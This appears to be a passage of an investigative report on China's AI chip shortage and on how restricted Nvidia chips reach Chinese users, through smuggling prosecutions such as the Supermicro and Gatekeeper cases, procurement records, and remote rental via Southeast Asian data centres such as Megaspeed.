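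These official accounts of showcase sites leave out how well the chips perform on demanding work, but one allows a rough check of their speed. China Telecom's centre in Wuqing, near Tianjin, has a cluster of about 10,000 Chinese cards, completed in 2024, with a total speed of 3.76 million trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is about 376 trillion per card, close to the published speed of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 38 per cent of an H100. By the US formula, such a chip scores about 6,000 (376 × 16). This is above the 4,800 threshold, which Chinese chips passed some time ago, so the chip would need a licence for China if the United States controlled its export. China still lacks chips as good as Nvidia's best, and it does not have enough of its own.

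### How many chips China can make

China's statistics office publishes only a total for integrated circuits, which counts AI processors together with the chips in washing machines, so outsiders have to estimate how many AI chips the country makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The American company xAI then had about that many at a single site in Memphis, most of them faster than Huawei's. Kessler had an interest in showing that US export controls worked. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its newer 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, which would put its 2025 output above Kessler's limit. Both estimates are now more than a year old, and the 2026 figure was a plan.

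The causes of the shortage are better known than its size. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese factories print the finest layers of a chip in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce errors, which reduce the number of working chips from each silicon wafer. Fast memory is the other bottleneck. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, when Chinese memory makers were well behind their foreign rivals.

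Chinese companies can partly make up for this by using more chips and more electricity. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it outperformed Nvidia's leading 72-chip system while drawing almost four times the power. Such systems are more practical on a windy plateau with spare electricity, which may be part of why Ding inspects power supplies and computing centres on the same trip. They don't solve the problem of chip supply, though, because each system uses more chips.

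In 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found that high-end chips and basic software still needed improvement, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph. Xi had singled out the same two areas a year earlier.

### Buying Chinese while smuggling American

Official pressure to use Chinese chips has grown since 2025. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30 per cent complete. In July 2026 a vice-premier reportedly used the word "traitors" while pressing the case for Chinese chips. The remark is known only from press reports, and without a text it is hard to tell whether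 it was a threat or just rhetoric.

This rhetoric seems at odds with the intelligence service secretly bringing in Nvidia chips, and there is some evidence of a real conflict. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs had stepped up checks for Nvidia chips at major ports, first to stop companies ordering the models made for China and then also to catch smuggled advanced ones. If both that report and the 21 November report are right, customs was trying to stop the kind of goods that the ministry was helping to bring in.

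But the two policies need not concern the same chips or the same buyers. The regulators put the most pressure on buyers of the H20 and other weakened models, which Huawei could nearly match, and on publicly funded data centres. Smugglers mostly sell chips that Huawei can't match, and companies training the largest models need those most. A government could sensibly reserve the ordinary market for its own chipmakers, who need the revenue, and quietly let a few leading labs have better hardware until Chinese supplies catch up. On this view covert acquisition is a stopgap, and it became more valuable when the H200 sales that Washington had allowed ended. Such a stopgap would be consistent with the four categories Xi set out in 2016.

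The stopgap explanation is the more persuasive of the two, but it assumes a good deal of coordination in Beijing that nobody has documented. Ministries in China compete, as they do elsewhere. The internet regulator worries about back doors, the industry ministry wants orders for Chinese factories, and the security minister, who has told the party that he will fight blockades, needs results. All three could act on the same slogan and still hinder each other. The commission exists partly to prevent this, but its plans are secret. A record of who received the chips the ministry allegedly helped to obtain would help to settle the matter. Deliveries to a handful of labs training large models would favour a deliberate stopgap, while sales to anyone who could pay would suggest that officers were helping traders they already knew.

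A stopgap could also last a long time. Chinese users' daily token consumption rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to China's National Data Administration. The country's AI computing capacity grew two and a half times in the year to March 2026, by Xinhua's count, which includes foreign chips. If demand keeps growing at anything like this rate, Huawei could double its output every year and still fall short. As long as it falls short, companies will keep looking for Nvidia chips, whether or not the ministry helps them.

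## How restricted chips are smuggled into China

Most public knowledge of chip smuggling comes from American criminal cases. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, five federal prosecutions had a total of fourteen defendants by December 2026. The methods are similar. Someone buys chips or servers openly, lies about who will use them, and sends them on to China without a licence. Officials call this diversion, and they use the term transshipment for sending goods through a third country.

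### The Supermicro case

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

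The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer. At their direction, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, though press reports often treat all of it as smuggled. Those few weeks in 2025 are the only period for which the announcement gives the value of the goods that reached China.

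Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. His plea proves nothing against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang, who lives in Taiwan, remains at large. Liaw's trial was originally set for November 2026 but has been postponed. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) gave the new date as March 2027, but EconoTimes more recently reported that Liaw was due in court on 3 May.

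Supermicro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

### From order to delivery

The scheme needed a buyer outside China, a company that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order. Prosecutors have not said which country Company-1 was in. In a separate case in Los Angeles, prosecutors said that shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no US licence at the time. If Company-1 was in one of those countries, no US official had to approve its orders, and Supermicro was mainly responsible for finding out who the buyer was.

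Nvidia could also have asked questions, since it supplies the chips and sometimes checks the final customer itself, and so could the New York banks that handled Company-1's payments. Modest checks would expose some false buyers. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that a company called Janford Realtor bought chips for China without having completed any property deals. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that prosecutors told the court the Tampa scheme had sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China by January 2025.

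Company-1's executives and the defendants then allegedly produced records that falsely stated Company-1 would run the servers itself. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to create false leases that suggested Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

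If this is right, the check failed because it was done inside the company. The compliance staff were looking for a fraud that a board member was helping to run, and the company earned money from every order it approved. A bank or a government officer would have been harder for the company to overrule.

Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to Company-1 from there. US customs could have inspected the servers as they left the country. Exporters must file an electronic declaration for goods worth $2,500 or more, as a Commerce Department agent explains in a sworn statement from another case (Fox 2025, *Criminal Complaint*). But an officer who opened a box would probably have found nothing wrong, because the boxes did contain Supermicro servers and were going to Taiwan.

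Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes in Southeast Asia to disguise them, then ship them to China. The firm's staff handled the machines and knew where they were going, so they could observe the diversion more directly than anyone at Supermicro's head office. Local customs officers could also have stopped the boxes, but they enforce their own country's laws, and a breach of US export rules does not necessarily violate those laws. Malaysia began requiring a permit for exports of American AI chips only in July 2025, two months after the spring shipments.

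Governments along the route can prosecute when they choose to. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. 74 of those servers allegedly entered China.

The defendants and brokers allegedly used encrypted messages to discuss where in China each delivery should go. Once the servers arrived there, American inspectors could no longer reach them, though the inspectors could still visit the warehouses where Company-1 was supposed to be keeping the servers.

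### The dummy servers

In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team audited Company-1's stock and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. One auditor was allegedly staying with a buyer elsewhere at the time. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for such visits with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines.

Counting boxes is a weak test because it doesn't distinguish dummies from real servers. Asking for a few machines to run a program would have exposed the replicas. Electricity bills would have been another clue. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 2,107 of them would need more than 20 megawatts. Even real servers sitting unplugged in a warehouse should have seemed odd, since AI hardware loses value quickly and few customers would buy so much of it without using it.

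The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December. On the eve of the inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers between boxes and dummies. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions. Prosecutors still had an indictment within three months. But the spring shipments had taken place seven months before the inspection, so spotting the dummies immediately could not have stopped them.

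### Operation Gatekeeper

Smugglers can buy restricted chips inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, did so through his company, Hao Global. He and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export in October 2025. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the case that December as Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million in wire transfers came from China to pay for them.

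The Wire China used court documents to follow Hsu's purchases from Lenovo, which sells servers and Nvidia hardware. He first bought sixty boards of H100s for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier took the boards from North Carolina to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Lenovo called it a standard domestic sale to a customer who had lied about his identity and paperwork. Since the declared customer was American, no export check applied until the goods left the country. The courier was better placed than Lenovo to notice that they were going to Hong Kong.

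The second order was for 2,400 chips at $55.6 million, supposedly for an AI company in Thailand. This time agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped the first batch in Atlanta in February 2025. The smugglers then switched to warehouses around New York. Workers there covered Nvidia's name with labels reading "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is a fake company, and the export papers described the chips as "adapters" or similar parts. The American warehouse firm had little information about the goods. Its orders typically gave the number, weight and size of the pallets, according to Fox.

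The paperwork had not exposed the shipment, but on 10 May 2025 a tip alerted agents to pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later an undercover agent saw people changing the labels, and BIS took the chips away. The would-be recipients thought the agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return. They sent a team to inspect the goods and paid the money into a government-controlled account. When they came back with three lorries, BIS formally detained the shipment.

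Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owned a small technology company in New York, of directing the relabelling. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of organising the inspection and helping to invent a story for BIS. Both pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors announced the case on the same day that President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Kenneth Hoyt, the judge overseeing the case in Houston, ordered the government to hand over internal White House communications about that policy. In June 2026 he withdrew the demand and postponed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

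The policy change does not make the earlier shipments legal, but a jury may wonder how dangerous they were. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that prosecutors might call a licensing officer to explain that the president's comments had not changed the rules at the time. Hsu's sentencing was originally set for 18 February 2026.

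### The Zheng, Kelly and English case

Compliance checks sometimes work. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English used the name of a Thai company to order 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

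That month English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly into emails about its compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai customer was on the thread. In February the chipmaker could not verify the Thai user, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English placed a second order, for 500 servers, in the name of another Thai company, and that sale fell through too.

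In CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said the complaint showed that its due diligence worked well. It did work here, although the buyers made detection easy by including a Chinese company in the correspondence. A better-organised group with help inside the seller, as prosecutors describe at Supermicro, would be much harder to catch. Gerut reported in May 2026 that Zheng was in custody without bail and that prosecutors had until June to bring formal charges.

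Whether Nvidia acted on every warning is in dispute. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that fifteen national security and AI policy specialists sent the Justice Department a letter on 17 November 2026. They asked it to investigate what Nvidia knew and whether the company kept selling to customers or middlemen after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips. The letter, organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, does not establish that Nvidia did anything wrong. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on it.

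### What trade and procurement records add

Criminal cases cover only the smugglers who were caught, so researchers have also searched public records. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found fifty diverted shipments worth an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. Together the shipments were worth $13.4 million, and prosecutors allege that the Supermicro scheme moved 38 times that value in a few weeks.

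The gap is partly due to C4ADS's method, which could count a shipment only if the available data named the chip. It would miss goods that a smuggler had declared as "adapters" and goods on routes for which it had no data. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an underestimate. They are good evidence that small, fairly careless diversion continued for years through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but they reveal little about how much went undetected.

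C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Chinese public institutions were therefore still getting such chips more than three years after the first controls, though the chips C4ADS found would fit in a few server racks. The institutions bought the chips through companies without the usual credentials, as part of much larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. An earlier C4ADS study, for a New York Times investigation in August 2024, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified twelve state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips, some of which were on the Entity List.

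The largest set of military records comes from Wirescreen, a business-intelligence company that studies Chinese firms. It reviewed about 3,800 procurement records for high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025. In about 500 of them, or 13 per cent, Chinese military units sought Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, which summarised a New York Times article on the research. The units came from nearly every branch of the armed forces, and some worked on war games, cyberattacks and simulations of nuclear explosions.

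The 500 procurement requests do not fully support the headline. A request shows that a unit wanted a chip and had money to spend, but not that anyone supplied it. Some of the requests may also have come before there was any need to smuggle, because the first controls date from October 2022 and Nvidia openly sold the A800 and H800 in China until late 2023. Even after that, Chinese law did not forbid buying the chips, which helps explain why military units could ask for them in documents that outsiders can read.

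Nvidia has argued that China's military would avoid American chips and has enough Chinese ones. The requests are strong evidence that the military did seek American chips, at least in the years they cover. Nvidia's spokesperson also said that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the documents mention. That is a fair point about training the largest models, but many military uses need fewer chips. One cybersecurity unit wanted A100 servers to run a password-cracking program. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that smuggled chips in quantities like those in Gatekeeper could go to research institutes or military users running simulations on small clusters.

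### Profit and the state

All three main cases can be explained without the involvement of an intelligence service. The US attorney in Manhattan, announcing the Supermicro charges, said the defendants had acted to "drive sales and generate revenues". Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists. They may run an honest trading company and then discover how much they can make by reselling GPUs. Export controls add to the temptation by making the chips scarce in China.

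The Chinese firms in the Gatekeeper documents also look commercial. The company behind the second order was a Hong Kong logistics firm linked to Shengda, a data-centre supplier in Shenzhen. An employee of Yuan's parent company said in a group chat that it was helping to recover the chips because the Hong Kong firm was a "best friend". Shengda had been one of the parent company's main suppliers, so the help looks like a favour between businesses. The people involved seem to have had no protection. They did not know that the US government had their chips, and they paid it a million dollars to get them back. An intelligence service might not have known either, but the episode gives little reason to think that one was guiding them.

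The best evidence of a state connection is that military units and public universities wanted restricted chips, and some of the universities got them. But a public body that puts out a tender is relying on the market to find a supplier, which it would have less need to do if a secret programme were delivering chips to chosen users. The Ministry of State Security could still have helped a supplier that won a tender, but nothing in the published records shows that it did.

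On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the FBI's counterintelligence chief, Roman Rozhavsky, says Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". Rozhavsky had referred to "buyers in China" in the Supermicro and Zheng cases, so the change of wording may be deliberate, though it could also be careless. In the same announcement the local prosecutor accused Lui of endangering national security "for profit". Both could be right, since a trader can sell to a government for money without taking orders from it. Even if prosecutors prove that the buyer was part of the Chinese state, it might have been another ministry, a public university or the army, with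 no involvement by the MSS.

Even when prosecutors can prove a sale, it is difficult to prove that the seller meant to benefit the Chinese government. In August 2026 a federal judge acquitted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage after a jury had convicted him. Ding had stolen trade secrets about Google's AI supercomputers, but prosecutors had not proved that he intended to help the Chinese government (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*).

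Smuggling charges require no such proof, but Liaw's trial could still reveal something about the buyers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and brokers exchanged messages about where in China the servers were to go, and Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

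## How Chinese companies rent restricted chips in data centres abroad

A company in China can train a model on H100s without importing them, by renting the chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia and using them over a network. This is called remote access, and US law did not restrict most of it until the licence rule of November 2026.

### How a rental works

The operator of a data centre abroad buys the servers, supplies power and cooling, and sells time on them. An operator whose main business is renting out AI chips is called a neocloud. A customer in Shanghai signs a contract, often through a subsidiary in Singapore, and receives login details. Its engineers connect from their own office, copy their training data to the operator's storage and start the training program.

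The customer's distance from the data centre matters little because most of the traffic is intermediate results that the chips constantly exchange inside the building. During training, the link to China carries mainly commands, progress reports and occasional saved copies of the model. When training ends, the customer downloads the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, these are about 810 gigabytes and take under two hours to download at one gigabit per second.

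Moving the training data can be a bigger problem. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. Sending the same data at 100 megabits a second would have taken about 74 days.

Renting has drawbacks that smuggling doesn't. The operator can cut the customer off, and the US government can press it to do so. Chinese engineers cannot take a rented chip apart to study it. An army unit would have good reason not to put secret work on a foreign company's machines, although it could conceal its involvement by using a commercial customer.

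### Why most of it was legal

The export controls apply when a chip moves to a new country or changes hands, and renting it out involves neither. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was a service, not an export of the computer. Chinese firms were therefore "technically permitted" to rent American chips in Southeast Asia, in the words of Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

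Since November 2023 Chinese companies and their subsidiaries had needed a licence to buy the chips for use abroad, though they could still rent them from a Malaysian owner. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

For example, The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a Californian server company partly owned by China's Inspur, had sold machines with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. The customer for their computing power was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Blackwell is the generation after the H100, and Washington does not allow its export to China. Based on the reported facts, nobody in this chain needed a US licence.

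Renting and smuggling can begin with the same purchase by a Southeast Asian company. The company may run the servers in its own data centre and rent them to Chinese customers, or it may break US law by sending them on to Shenzhen without a licence. The Financial Times found a similar overlap in the trade around Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. According to its investigation, carried by The Business Times as *Alice Huang’s links to the chip underworld* (2026), the trade needs a group allowed to buy chips, customers who do not breach the restrictions, and an underground network that moves goods into China and money out. The companies involved did not necessarily know about the whole operation, so an honest data-centre firm could have been part of it.

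### Megaspeed's origins and owners

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road had bought Alice Huang's cloud business, Osmanthus, in 2019, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026). About five months after the first chip controls, 7Road sold the subsidiary to Huang Le Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that Huang controlled and that bore her Chinese name. In November 2023, Huang Le Ltd. sold Megaspeed to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, according to the Thai news site Thairath Online.

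That sale happened the month BIS began requiring licences for companies with Chinese parents. With Tan as its owner, Megaspeed could present itself as Singaporean in both ownership and location. This may not have been the reason for the sale, because the rule depended on where the parent company was headquartered, and a parent in the British Virgin Islands might also have been acceptable.

Tan has been hard to find. Megaspeed's head office is in a glass skyscraper overlooking Marina Bay (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). In *THE MEGASPEED MYSTERY*, Cheong and Lim (2025) traced the address of another of Tan's companies, Monster Investment, to a co-working space in a Singapore suburb, where the receptionist had no record of it as a member.

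C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of ultimate beneficial owners (the people who in the end profit from or control a company) who "may have ties" to China. Such ties would not by themselves mean that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company. But if it did have a parent company headquartered in China, its purchases after November 2023 would have needed licences even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

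Formal ownership may not show who ran the business either. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that Alice Huang was still chief executive when US officials inspected Megaspeed in 2025. The company says she left on 30 August that year.

The Financial Times traces the wider network back to Inspur, one of Nvidia's largest server partners in China. Washington put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 but left out its American unit, now called Aivres, which kept trading with Nvidia. According to *Alice Huang chip network* (Stanciuc, 2026), some of Inspur's Chinese clients then turned to Century Huatong, a gaming group that had moved into data centres. People familiar with the plan told the newspaper that it was to use an offshore shell company branded as a neocloud. Nvidia staff had questioned whether Aivres should count as a partner,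 but Nvidia concluded that Aivres met all the export rules.

### What Megaspeed bought

Between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs. The figures, which Crypto News Navigator repeats, come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. More than half of the hardware was from the Blackwell line. C4ADS gives the same total but credits it to press reports, so it is probably not an independent count.

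Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Its imports were worth about 800 times that sum, not the "many thousands of times" reported by Thairath Online. The gap is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than it looks, because neoclouds commonly buy hardware with borrowed money or customers' advance payments, but it does raise the question of who paid for the imports.

Larger figures are also in circulation, but they measure different things.

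| Value | What it measures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least $4.6 billion | Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed imported into Malaysia and Indonesia | Customs records, in Crypto News Navigator |
| At least $7.5 billion | Shipments to Chinese businesses that Megaspeed helped to arrange | The Information, in China Money Network |
| Nearly $12 billion | Orders for top-end chips for Chinese companies that Megaspeed arranged | The Wall Street Journal, in Inquisitr |

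An order may never be delivered, and chips shipped to a Chinese business may go to another country. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI* blurs the difference between supplying a Chinese business and shipping to China. It describes Huang as helping to move 240,000 banned chips "into China", mostly H100s and H200s. That is 104,000 more than the customs records show Megaspeed importing. If the 240,000 figure is right, many of the chips must have gone through other companies or by routes that the records miss.

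### Where the chips went

Megaspeed used some of the chips as it had said it would. At many of its Southeast Asian sites, it leases Nvidia capacity to Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. A gap in the rules allowed an Nvidia client to rent to Alibaba from Malaysia legally. Alibaba's shareholders have since sued the company for allegedly hiding ties to Alice Huang.

US officials suspect that other chips went on to China. One reason is that the number of chips in the trade records doesn't match the number Megaspeed appears to have installed. Another is that US personnel found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in their boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in southern Malaysia, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

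The chips may have been in boxes because the park was still under construction, as an operator may receive its servers before the power is ready. They could equally have been waiting to be shipped elsewhere. A later visit to check whether the same machines were running would distinguish between these explanations, and so would the electricity bills. If each used as much power as an H100, 136,000 GPUs would draw about 170 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide or fake.

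US intelligence agencies also have shipping records that show the part Alice Huang and her business partner, Kang Wei, played in a network of Southeast Asian companies, according to people familiar with the intelligence. These sources linked the network only to "possible" smuggling in *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Straits Times.

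Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes William George, an investigator who works with trade data, as telling CNN that it was "incredibly hard" to look at Megaspeed and not see a state-sponsored network for evading the controls. Megaspeed's growth was extraordinary, but Chinese cloud companies had a large, lawful demand for rented chips, and a firm that met it would also have grown very quickly.

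### The inquiries and the replies

The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 after it noticed "suspicious activity". In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. US officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case, which is now a criminal investigation.

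Singapore opened its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. It held Alice Huang's passport from June 2025 until February 2026. In July 2025 it asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help getting information from Supermicro, which had supplied Megaspeed with servers, and says repeated requests produced little. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs found insufficient evidence that Huang had committed an offence. It gave her a stern warning, let her leave and barred her from returning, because she had given inaccurate information "to downplay her role" at Megaspeed. The inquiry was not about espionage, and other parts of it continue.

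Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a company statement dated 23 December 2025, which said that inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had "confirmed" that there was no evidence of illegal chip transfers. The US agencies have not cleared the company, however, and in November 2026 they promised to bring "the full extent of the law" against any crime they found. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case also show that the reliability of an inspection depends on what the inspectors check.

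World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Nvidia defended its sales to Megaspeed in 2025, saying it had done its due diligence and found no diversion. Nvidia also said it regarded Megaspeed as a non-Chinese company, based in Singapore, that complied with US law. In November 2026 it described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". That statement is hard to reconcile with the "no sell" listing, although a supplier might reasonably stop selling to a customer under investigation without believing the accusation.

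Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a more carefully worded claim in his opening statement to Congress on 1 December. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed would divert them to China. That claim does not address what Nvidia should have suspected.

### Chinese state money and the Strider analysis

While Alice Huang ran a company that put chips in Southeast Asia, her associates were building data centres in China. The New York Times described this work in its report of 20 November 2026, drawing on corporate filings and an analysis by Strider, which employs former intelligence officers and China specialists. Strider traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government money through companies linked to Huang's family or associates. Some of the money paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips.

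The Israeli site ynet's *תחקיר הניו יורק טיימס* (2026) reports in Hebrew that Strider's analysis and the filings connect Alice Huang, her sister Huang Yu and Kang Wei, an investor, to a network of companies. The network links official Nvidia partners, which can buy advanced chips, to projects with ties to the Chinese government and military.

Kang is central to the Chinese end. Kommersant's *NYT узнала о связях любовницы бывшего главы Nvidia Элис Хуанг* (2026) reports that he built data centres with state backing through an investment firm, Hexi Capital, and a company called Century Longteng. People who know Kang and Alice Huang say the two long presented themselves as married, though it is unclear whether they legally are. Kang had already worked with officials in 2018, when local officials in Shanghai put him in charge of Phicomm, a router company whose customers had lost nearly $2 billion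 in a fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Scams, lawsuits and data centres* (2026). Phicomm's founder was sentenced to life in prison over the fraud.

The defence links are mostly indirect. Some companies in the network co-own a cybersecurity venture with an arm of China's main military electronics group. Others lease servers containing Nvidia chips, using finance from an affiliate of China's largest military aircraft maker.

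The joint venture is stronger evidence than the lease, because its partners presumably work together. China's big state-owned groups have finance arms that lend to all sorts of businesses, and having a sister company that makes fighter jets does not give a lender access to the servers. Government money is also weak evidence of military purpose, because Chinese local governments have invested heavily in ordinary data centres. The New York Times noted that the research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used the computing power.

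In 2021 Hexi, in which Alice Huang held a stake, bought 27 per cent of Century Longteng, which controlled 50.1 per cent of a Shenzhen company whose main customer was Huawei Cloud. Here too, CNBC could not establish whether the company's data centre had bought or used Nvidia chips. Hexi sold its stake in Century Longteng in 2024.

On 2 December 2026, The New York Times reported stronger evidence that restricted chips had reached the network's Chinese companies. Its reporters had gone through hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank, in which companies list servers pledged as security for loans. The filings give serial numbers but do not name Nvidia, so the reporters looked the numbers up on the websites of the manufacturers, Supermicro and Gigabyte. They found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui that are connected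 to Alice Huang and her family. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 had Blackwell chips, according to the article, which The Straits Times carried as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026).

Kang chaired one of the three, Wuhu Century Longteng, until 2024. Many of the filings date from before December 2025, when President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China. Supermicro says it did not do business with these companies. The filings are good evidence of diversion, but they don't show that Megaspeed carried it out, because a serial number identifies a machine and not the person who brought it into China. At eight GPUs per server, 400 servers would hold about 3,200 GPUs, or 2 per cent of the number Megaspeed imported.

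### The Singapore fraud charges

On 27 February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men, Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Li Ming, with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the servers. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told reporters that the case began with a tip-off and not an American request, according to a briefing published by his ministry. Because the charges are for fraud under Singapore law, prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to a supplier, but not that the chips reached China.

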